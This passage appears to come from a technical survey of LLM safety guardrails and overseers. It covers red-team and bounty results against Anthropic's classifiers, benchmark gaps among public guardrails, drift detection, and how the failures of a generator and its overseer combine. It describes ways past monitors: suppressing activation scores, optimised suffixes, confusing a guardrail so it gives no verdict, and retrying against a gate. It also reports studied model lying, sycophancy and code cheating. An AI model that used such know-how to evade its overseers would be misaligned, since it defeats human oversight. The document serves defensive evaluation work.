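In the final system, the activation classifier checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate exchange classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the activation classifier. An attacker who kept the activation score low enough would avoid the second check. Anthropic argues that a generator's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The red-teamers had only ordinary API access, so their results can't show whether that holds against an attacker with access to the model's gradients.

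The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions. Sharma and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four. But at the two-stage system's rate of vulnerabilities per query, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 1.7 vulnerabilities, with a 48% chance of finding at most one. The data therefore show a large saving in compute with no sign of lost robustness, but they do not show that the final system is more robust than the two-stage system.

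The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the rebuilt first-generation system had a refusal rate of 0.073% in the new comparison, so the drop from that version is about a third. The two-stage system had a lower refusal rate than the final system.

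Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries. A footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. By the 3/n rule, the bounty result would limit the rate of universal jailbreaks to about 5 per million queries, but only for people who search as the participants did. Sharma and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract describes the same two-stage system and reports that no attack got answers to all eight questions, without mentioning the experts' success. The paper reports no such outside success against the final system, but that system also received about a third as many bounty queries.

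A classifier, however accurate, protects only the traffic it screens. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), an article about the company's own disclosures, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed this gap.

Anthropic has since added another layer that reuses the generator's work. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after replying. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 1% of the others. This false-alarm rate is 20 times the final system's refusal rate, which is tolerable when a flag leads to a review instead of a block. A jailbreak that influences the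 generator's reply might also influence its assessment, so measuring agreement with another classifier on past conversations can't replace testing with adaptive attacks.

### What an attack costs the attacker

Attacks that get past a guardrail often make the generator less capable, because it has to follow complicated instructions while answering the question. Sharma and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left 49% of the model's margin over guessing and the second left 15%.

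An attacker who needs a correct dose may therefore get an unreliable one, but this loss of ability isn't a dependable safeguard. The loss differed by 17 points between the two attacks, and Sharma and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce ability less. Neither attack used replies that only make sense alongside the message, so these figures don't measure how much ability would be lost in attacks that do.

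### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Most developers can't run a bounty programme and instead choose a public guardrail by its benchmark score. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guardrail models in November 2025 on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Most of the new prompts put a harmful aim in a professional setting, such as business or research.

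Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks or even been trained on the test prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove this.

Part of the gap arises simply because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns below give estimates of how many harmful prompts each model caught, assuming it handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

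| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The gap is real for the three best models and about as large as Young reports, but nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point gap disappears. The small gap that remains doesn't show that it generalises well, because the model caught few harmful prompts of either kind.

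The new prompts may also have been harder to label. One published example asks how to protect against a type of manipulation, a question many companies would want their assistant to answer. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail that reads one message can't determine the sender's intent. Young wrote the prompts for this study and acknowledges that they may favour attack styles expected to succeed.

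The models also blocked prompts at very different rates. Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B version. Young takes this and a similar result for Google's ShieldGemma as evidence that smaller guardrails may generalise better. But the smaller Llama Guard blocked 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one. Comparing the two with both set to block the same share of harmless prompts would show whether the smaller model is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just blocks more of both.

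### Guardrails that fail to give a verdict

Two of the ten models sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Young counted these answers with software that looked for long, conversational text, and checked a sample by hand. Such answers made up 13.6% of the responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Both models had started as general assistants, and Young suspects that some prompts bring back that earlier behaviour.

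Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss, because the guardrail itself produces harmful text. A customer would see that text only if the shop's website displayed it, and the website would normally use just the guardrail's verdict. The website would still need a rule for responses that contain no verdict. If it treats them as safe, an attacker can get through by confusing the guardrail, but if it treats them as unsafe, a saboteur can block harmless messages the same way.

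An overseer model can also fail to return a verdict because it runs out of tokens. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used reasoning models as overseers and limited how many tokens they could produce. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models, including OpenAI's o3, ran out before giving a valid score on any of 100 inputs, and the software recorded a default score instead. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed about 46 tokens on harmless inputs and about 117 on harmful inputs with an optimised suffix. A developer who tested the limit only on harmless messages could therefore set it too low to get reliable verdicts on these harmful inputs.

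### When the traffic changes

A guardrail that works on release day may do worse as users and attackers change what they write. In mid-2026, after Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier against it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Retraining can also push false refusals to the limit a developer will accept. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

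Waiting for somebody to report a bypass is slow, so Leong tested whether software could notice a change from the guardrail's scores alone. The method compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the test uses the largest difference between the two:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 60% of the recent scores are, D is at least 0.35. The software raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold that D rarely reached on unchanged traffic.

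Leong ran 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. In the corrected version of this study, which first appeared in June 2026, the method detected 86.8% of the changes without also raising a false alarm. In the other 13.2%, it raised an alarm before the change or on a comparison stream that had none. It never missed a change altogether. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 messages.

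The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change. Paraphrased harmful prompts took 28 messages to detect with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma. Optimised suffixes took 37 messages with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A developer who switches guardrails would therefore have to measure the delay again.

These delays are short because the test was easy. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts and then switched entirely to the changed ones, most of them harmful. In a simulation that mixed the changed prompts into harmless traffic, the method detected them at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of messages. Two other methods, which accumulate small deviations, reached that detection rate at 4% but took over 900 messages. Attacks make up 0.2% of messages in the shop's example, far below either level.

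When Leong added programming, creative writing and other ordinary, harmless material to the traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%, so the shop should set its threshold using its own customers' messages.

A classifier can also become less accurate without a clear change in its scores. Leong tested the monitor on 22 prompts with suffixes that had made DeBERTa classify harmful requests as safe. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because the successful attacks had the same low scores as harmless messages. In a separate test, Llama Guard, which the attacker had not targeted, disagreed sharply with DeBERTa on 37 of 49 inputs that DeBERTa had misclassified. A second classifier can thus reveal attacks that can't be detected from the first one's scores, at least when the attacker hasn't prepared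 for it.

### When the policy is different

An off-the-shelf guardrail enforces the policy it learned in training, which may differ from the developer's. For example, a general safety classifier would not normally flag advice about ibuprofen, even if the developer prohibits it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026), Sandoval and Topcu correct such a guardrail without retraining it. They add two small classifiers that read the guardrail's activations and estimate the probability that its verdict conflicts with the developer's policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

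One classifier handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict lets harmful content through, a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks harmless content, and the two errors leave different traces in the activations. In all 60 comparisons, using two classifiers gave better agreement with the policy than using one.

Sandoval and Topcu tried the method on three guardrails and two sets of exchanges. GPT-5-Nano supplied the correct labels by applying the written policy. The original guardrail missed some unsafe exchanges, and the third column gives the share of these that the correction caught.

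| Guardrail and data | Agreement with policy | Missed unsafe exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
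| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

The largest gains in catching harmful exchanges came with more over-refusal. After the correction, Beaver caught 81% of the harmful exchanges it had missed on PKU-SafeRLHF, but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones as before. These datasets contain a lot of borderline material, so over-refusal would probably rise less on the shop's ordinary traffic. In the three cases where over-refusal fell, the correction also caught more harmful exchanges.

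The small classifiers learned from GPT-5-Nano's labels, and the table scores them against the same model's labels. Agreement with human labels rose in four of the six cases. In the other two, the guardrail initially agreed with human labels more than GPT-5-Nano did, and the correction lowered its agreement towards GPT-5-Nano's level. A developer who uses a model to apply the policy therefore gets that model's interpretation of the policy, including its mistakes.

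Sandoval and Topcu also used the estimates to detect changes in traffic. They gradually mixed in exchanges from a category of harm that the small classifiers had never encountered, until these made up 30% of the traffic. The monitor for Llama Guard 3 raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the traffic. By then, about 420 such exchanges would have arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a change. A monitor like Leong's, which compares only the scores, detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 runs.

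After an alarm, the developer labels a few hundred recent exchanges and retrains the small classifiers. In a separate experiment, retraining met the required standard in 79 of 100 cases, usually with 600 labels. The standard allowed results up to 5 points worse than before the change. The retrained classifiers caught more unsafe exchanges than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 cases. In many of the other 35, the old classifiers may already have been good enough. The 21 cases that missed the standard would have required retraining the guardrail itself.

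The correction needs access to the guardrail's activations, which a hosted service may not provide. It also gives an attacker another component to target. The changes in these experiments followed a fixed schedule, and Sandoval and Topcu didn't test an attacker who looks for exchanges that both the guardrail and its correction accept.

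## Reading results when the overseer and the generator are trained separately

A guardrail and the generator it monitors usually come from different training runs, and often from different companies, each with its own test results. Suppose the generator complies with 5% of attacks and the guardrail misses 5%. A developer can't work out from those two figures how many attacks get past both, because that depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks.

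### What "separately" can mean

An overseer and a generator may differ in their training data, weights, objectives or the information they receive at run time, but they rarely differ in all of these. Llama Guard was trained to classify conversations and Llama 2 Chat to take part in them, but both started from the same Llama 2 base model. A language or subject that the base model's training data barely covered may therefore be a weak spot for both. Models from different companies share less, but they were probably trained on much of the same web text and many of the same published jailbreaks.

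Developers sometimes deliberately build the overseer from parts of the generator. When Claude assesses its own conversations after replying, the generator and the overseer have the same weights and differ only in their task. An activation classifier has its own small set of weights and its own objective, but its input is the generator's activations. An input that distorts those activations could therefore distort the classifier's output too.

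Complete separation also has a drawback, because it leaves the overseer without information that the generator has. An output classifier that receives "Two, every six hours" without the question can't determine whether the answer is about painkillers or ice packs, however independent its training was.

### Do the failure rates multiply?

If the overseer and the generator each fail on 5% of attacks, multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, or one attack in 400, on which both fail. The argument for multiplying is that separately trained parts make different mistakes, so their failures are independent.

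The evidence that separately trained models make different mistakes is mixed. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard disagreed with DeBERTa on most of the inputs that DeBERTa misclassified, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its judges gave the same wrong verdict on several kinds of request. Both results compare overseers with each other. An overseer and a generator have different tasks, so their mistakes may overlap less, but only testing both on the same attacks can show this.

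The step from different mistakes to independent failures is weaker still, because some attacks are hard for almost any model. Let g(x) be the chance that the generator fails on attack x, and o(x) the chance that the overseer does. Even if the two fail independently on each particular attack, the rate over all attacks is

joint rate = average of g(x)·o(x) = (average g)·(average o) + covariance of g and o

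The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for one part tend to be hard for the other. Suppose both parts fail 80% of the time on a hard 4% of attacks. To reach 5% overall, each must fail on 1.875% of the rest:

0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 0.05

The joint rate is then

0.04 × 0.8² + 0.96 × 0.01875² = 0.0256 + 0.0003 ≈ 2.6%

This is ten times the rate that independence predicts, although each part's failure rate is unchanged. When each part fails on 5% of attacks, the joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0%, if they never fail on the same attack, to 5%, if they always fail on the same attacks.

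An attacker who finds the hard 4% succeeds on 64% of attempts, and has about a 95% chance of succeeding within three if the attempts are independent. Finding this group takes little effort. An attacker choosing at random needs 39 attempts on average for a first success, compared with 400 if the generator and overseer failed independently, and that success almost certainly comes from the hard group.

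There is an exact formula that doesn't assume independence:

share of attacks that succeed = share the generator complies with × share of those the overseer misses

In the example, the second factor, the overseer's miss rate on attacks that work on the generator, is 52%, even though the overseer misses only 5% of all attacks. A developer therefore has to test the overseer on those attacks. A public benchmark, or a collection of harmful replies from another model, measures a different miss rate.

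### Which part stopped the attack

A red team can keep the two parts' contributions apart by recording both results for every attack. With 1,000 attacks, the example gives this table:

| | Overseer caught it | Overseer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator complied | 24, stopped only by the overseer | 26, attack succeeded |
| Generator refused | 926, either part would have stopped it | 24, stopped only by the generator |

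To fill in all four cells, the testers let the generator respond to every attack and have the overseer record its verdicts without blocking anything. The overseer in this table reads the request, so it can give a verdict whatever the generator does. An overseer that reads only replies has no harmful reply to catch when the generator refuses, so the bottom row gives no information about that kind of overseer.

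A weak overseer can go unnoticed when the generator refuses most attacks. Suppose a generator complies with 20 of 1,000 attacks. One output classifier catches 19 of the 20 harmful replies and another catches 10. The attack success rates are 0.1% and 1%, and a developer might accept either. If the developer later switches to a generator that complies with 400 of the attacks, and the classifiers catch the same shares of harmful replies, the rates rise to 2% and 20%.

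If 1,000 attacks draw only 20 harmful replies from the generator, they test the overseer on only 20 cases. An overseer that catches all 20 could still miss up to about 15% of harmful replies by the 3/n rule, where n is 20. A strong overseer can also hide a weak generator, which matters if somebody leaves the overseer switched off, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers.

Outsiders who test a hosted model can't fill in the whole table. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index of December 2026 fills in part of it by separating refusals by the API, the interface customers use to reach the model, from refusals by the model itself. That gives three outcomes instead of four. In the example, if the overseer checks each request first, a tester would count 950 API refusals, 24 model refusals and 26 answers. The model would seem to refuse only about half of the attacks that reach it, although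 it refuses 95% when tested alone. If the overseer checked after the generator replied, the same two parts would produce 950 model refusals and 24 API refusals. The split therefore depends on the order of the checks as well as on how good each part is.

For the index, Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any safeguards that run there, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Testing open models this way reflects what a determined attacker would face, since anyone with a copy can leave the guardrail off. But the shop would serve an open model on its website behind its own guardrail, and the index has no score for that combination.

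The service around a model may account for much of its refusal rate. *RefusalBench*, a test with biological research prompts, covered 19 frontier models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, which would turn a refusal rate of 10% into 70%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 6 to 78 when the analysis groups results by model. *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the access path rather than the model's weights, because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code. This evidence is indirect, because the code doesn't show what the model would have written if the request had reached it.

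### When the generator changes

Suppose the shop's supplier improves the generator so that it refuses all of the easier 96% of attacks but does no better on the hard 4%. It now complies with 3.2% of attacks instead of 5%, so the supplier can truthfully report a reduction of more than a third. But the overseer misses 80% of the remaining attacks, so the joint rate only falls from 2.59% to 2.56%. The overseer's miss rate on successful attacks has risen from 52% to 80%, even though the overseer itself hasn't changed.

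A new generator can also fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour, with a second form of training to keep its ordinary replies unchanged. In one test, the model answered science questions placed in a dangerous context, and the researchers counted a lie when it abandoned an answer it otherwise gave consistently. The original model lied in 46 of 4,157 cases and the fine-tuned one in 37. The rates are similar, but the original model had not lied on 14 of the 29 questions on which the fine-tuned model did. A developer who had tested an overseer only on the original model's lies would not have covered about half of the questions on which the fine-tuned model lied.

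The replies also changed in other ways. On one group of training prompts, their median length fell from 462 words to 314, and only 34% of the descriptions the researchers had collected of the original replies still fitted the new ones. The real shift is probably smaller than the 34% suggests, because each description was of one particular reply and some would also fail to fit a second reply from the original model. On average, most of the overseers the researchers tried did better on the new model than on the old one, so the shift did not make oversight harder in this case.

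### Training the generator against the filter

Developers sometimes tune a generator so that fewer of its replies are blocked. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue that this pushes replies towards the filter's decision boundary, the score at which it starts to block. If the filter blocks at 0.5 and training rewards any reply that gets through, replies that score 0.49 and 0.01 get the same reward. Training therefore doesn't push replies further from the boundary. Near the boundary, a small error by the filter can block a harmless reply or let a harmful one through.

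They also show why the boundary is the worst place for a reply to be. Suppose the system gains 1 for showing a safe reply or blocking a harmful one and loses 1 for the opposite, and let p be the probability that a reply is harmful. Then

value of showing = 1 − 2p, value of blocking = 2p − 1

A good filter picks the larger of the two, which is |1 − 2p|. That is 0.8 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, but zero when p is 0.5. Ball and Haupt prove the same for a wider range of values, as long as a higher filter score never makes showing a reply better or blocking it worse.

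Boundary Guidance rewards the generator for helpfulness and for outputs whose filter scores are far from 0.5. It was tested on four open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. A language model then judged the outputs that passed the filter. Harmfulness fell on all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B, while helpfulness stayed about the same on three and rose on the smallest.

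These results don't establish that replies drift towards the boundary, because Ball and Haupt compared their tuned models with untuned ones and did not train a version simply to avoid being blocked. Such a version would show whether replies gather near 0.5, and how much of the improvement comes from keeping them away from it. The drift also depends on the reward. If a developer rewards lower scores all the way down, instead of rewarding every unblocked reply equally, the generator has a reason to keep lowering the score even after a reply is no longer blocked.

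A failed variant is more informative about separately trained parts. Ball and Haupt rewarded clearly harmful replies to harmful requests, expecting the filter to catch them easily. Harmfulness instead rose on three of the four models, including from 0.14 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-14B. The generators refused less, and the filter missed some of what they wrote instead of refusing. In the two-by-two table, training moved attacks from the bottom row to the top, and some landed in the cell where the overseer misses.

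Replacing the filter that a generator was tuned against could undo the benefit of the tuning, because a reply that one classifier rates as clearly safe may be close to another's decision boundary. Ball and Haupt leave this case to future work. They also warn that their method could lead a generator to produce more of the harmful replies that the filter classifies as safe with high confidence.

### Domain certification

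All the results so far depend on which generator the overseer was paired with. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a bound that doesn't. They want to limit the probability that a system gives a particular off-topic reply, whatever the prompt. If M(y|x) is the probability that the system answers prompt x with reply y, and F is the set of forbidden replies, the certificate is

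M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every reply y in F

Their system uses a second, much smaller language model as a guide. The guide learns only from text on the permitted topic and never receives the prompt, so an attacker's wording can't directly change the probability G(y) that it gives a reply. The generator proposes a reply y of N tokens, and the system accepts it only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

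where L(y|x) is the generator's own probability for the reply and k sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails the test, the generator tries again, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer.

The bound follows in two steps. On one try, the system can output y only if the generator proposes it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and only if L(y|x) is no larger than 2^(kN) · G(y). With T tries the probability is at most T times as large, so

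M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The generator doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound would still hold if the shop replaced the generator or an attacker took complete control of its output, as long as the system computes L correctly.

For a reply of ten tokens, with k = 3 and T = 1, 2^(kN) is about a billion. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of one in a thousand, G(y) is 10⁻³⁰ and the system produces that reply with probability at most 10⁻²¹. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic reply a probability of one in four, the bound is about 1,000, which doesn't restrict the system.

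Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the generator and a 184-million-parameter guide. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected about 15% of good answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

The certificate covers only individual replies in a finite test collection, here answers to general-knowledge questions. An attacker usually doesn't care about exact wording. If any of 100,000 wordings would serve the attacker, bounds of 10⁻⁵ on each add up to 1, which rules out nothing. For all forbidden replies of N tokens together, the formula gives T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide itself writes one of them, but nobody can list those replies to compute that probability.

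The guide doesn't see the prompt, which protects it from attackers but also leaves it without context. Like the output classifier, it can't determine whether "Two, every six hours" refers to ice packs or painkillers. Its language understanding is also limited, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that it may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The method could keep the shop's assistant from writing tax advice, but it would be much less useful for preventing a wrong dose from a system whose permitted topic is medicine.

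### A gate that works with any generator

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, examine when a safety guarantee still holds after the generator is replaced. They work in control engineering, where a generator proposes actions for a machine and a gate determines which ones are carried out. The generator may be a language model, and the theory allows it to retry, to have all the information the gate has, and to be hostile.

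A gate that checks proposals one by one can fail when the generator keeps retrying. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the gate wrongly passes each with probability 5%. If its errors are independent, it passes at least one of 10 proposals with probability 40%, and at least one of 50 with probability 92%. If it instead gives the same verdict every time, retrying doesn't help the generator. So although independence between the generator and the overseer lowers their joint failure rate, independence between the overseer's repeated checks helps a generator that keeps trying.

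Wan and colleagues instead have the gate draw up a list of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. Anything not on the list triggers a fallback that engineers have certified in advance. They prove that the worst possible generator carries out an unsafe action exactly as often as the list contains one. Over a whole run, for any generator,

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is wrong at any point, εₜ is the chance that it produces a bad list at step t despite a correct estimate, and η is the chance that the advance certificate for the system fails. If fixed rules produce the list, every εₜ is zero. In that case, with Γ at 0.5% and η at 0.1%, the bound would be 0.6%, and replacing the generator mid-run would not change it.

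The guarantee holds only if the generator can't bypass the gate or cause it to lengthen its list, for example by reporting high confidence. It also requires someone to work out which actions are safe, a task Wan and colleagues leave to others. They present proofs but no experiments, and nobody has tested the scheme on a language model.

The shop could come close to these conditions for actions such as looking up an order or paying a refund. If the gate can't confirm whether a parcel has come back, it can permit a message to the warehouse and withhold the refund. The conditions are harder to meet for free text. A guardrail with a fixed threshold also defines a permitted list, which is every reply it would let through, but each successful attack proves that this list contains a harmful reply. The guardrail's failure rate against the worst possible generator is therefore 100%, and any lower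 rate depends on the generator used in the test.

A second theorem concerns what a gate can know. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let α be the gate's risk of permitting something unsafe in the second situation, β the chance that it withholds the action in the first, and δ the distance between what it observes in the two, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Then

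α + β + δ ≥ 1

Two customers might send the same question about a painkiller that is dangerous for the second because of a condition neither has mentioned. Here δ is 0, so a guardrail that lets the answer through to the first customer 90% of the time must do the same for the second. If the guardrail asks about the condition and δ rises to 0.7, it could in principle cut the second customer's rate to 20% while keeping the first's at 90%. The formula doesn't depend on how the overseer was trained, so no training method can make up for the missing information.

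### An overseer inside the generator

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes an overseer that uses the same weights and activations as the generator. The researchers added an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, beside the user and the assistant, to answer questions about what the assistant did or would do. In training, they rewarded the observer only for answers that matched the assistant's actual behaviour.

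They compared it with other overseers on five tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the overseer gives a higher score to a randomly chosen transcript with the unwanted behaviour than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Overseer | Shares the assistant's weights | Had the observer's training data | Mean AUROC |
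|---|---|---|---|
| Observer role | Yes | Yes | 0.907 |
| The assistant after honesty training, asked directly | Yes | No | 0.864 |
| External transcript monitor, GLM-5.3 | No | No | 0.828 |
| The assistant, asked directly | Yes | No | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small | No | Yes | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | No | Yes | 0.647 |

The overseers that did better than GLM-5.3 all shared the assistant's weights and had extra training, either on the observer's data or in general honesty. Shared weights alone were not enough, since the original assistant did worse than an outside model when asked about its own conduct. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, which are larger than the assistant, trained on the same questions and answers but did not do better than GLM-5.3. The researchers conclude that access to the assistant's internals helps.

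The gap between 0.907 and 0.684 probably exaggerates how much sharing weights helps. An appendix gives Inkling-Small a score of at most 0.663. One of the five tests contains false claims to be human or to have run code, which an overseer can often recognise from the transcript alone. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on this test, but Inkling-Small scored between 0.58 and 0.63, and Nemotron scored about the same. Since the test often requires no inside information, something else must have held these two models back, perhaps the training itself. Their scores before that training would settle this, but the paper doesn't include them. The difference between the observer and GLM-5.3 is a better guide to how much sharing weights helps, and it is much smaller.

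The gap between the observer and GLM-5.3 also disappeared when both models reasoned before giving a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822. The researchers attribute this to the answer format, since a single stated percentage carries less detail than the token probabilities used for the first set of scores.

None of these tests was adversarial, since nobody searched for inputs that would make the assistant misbehave and the observer overlook it. Shared weights could do the most damage with such inputs. A text that leads the assistant to treat a harmful request as harmless might do the same to the observer, because both rely on the same internal representation of the request. The researchers raise a related worry, that flaws in the assistant's training could spread to the observer. They advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because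 this could teach it to evade them.

The experiment covered one model, and the test for cheating had only 40 items. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful guardrail. If 10% of harmless transcripts scored above every harmful one and the rest scored below them all, AUROC would be 0.9, but a guardrail limited to blocking 0.1% of harmless transcripts would catch none of the harmful ones.

### Overseers that miss different cases

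A developer can combine an overseer that has inside information about the generator with one that is trained separately. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 harmful replies. If they miss the same 10, the second overseer catches nothing extra. If their misses are independent, about one reply gets past both, and if their misses never overlap, none does. The benefit of adding the second overseer therefore depends less on its accuracy than on whether it misses the same replies as the first. A second overseer also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, blocking every message that either one flags could block up to 2% of them.

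The tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggest that an activation classifier pairs well with an external one, because their errors overlap less than those of two external classifiers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives a similar hint about activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. After the researchers trained the assistant to be more honest, GLM-5.3's score for detecting the assistant's sycophancy from transcripts rose from 0.697 to 0.785, while the activation oracle's score stayed at 0.64. After observer training, the oracle's score rose to 0.829, above GLM-5.3's 0.799. The two methods evidently respond to different changes in the generator. However, these scores are averages over different sets of transcripts and don't show whether the two methods miss different individual replies.

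An attacker who can measure both classifiers' scores would look for cases that both miss. The classifiers also need different upkeep when the shop's supplier replaces the generator. The shop has to retrain the activation classifier, because the same activation values mean something else in the new model. The external classifier can keep running, but the shop has to retest it because its miss rate was measured on the old generator's replies.
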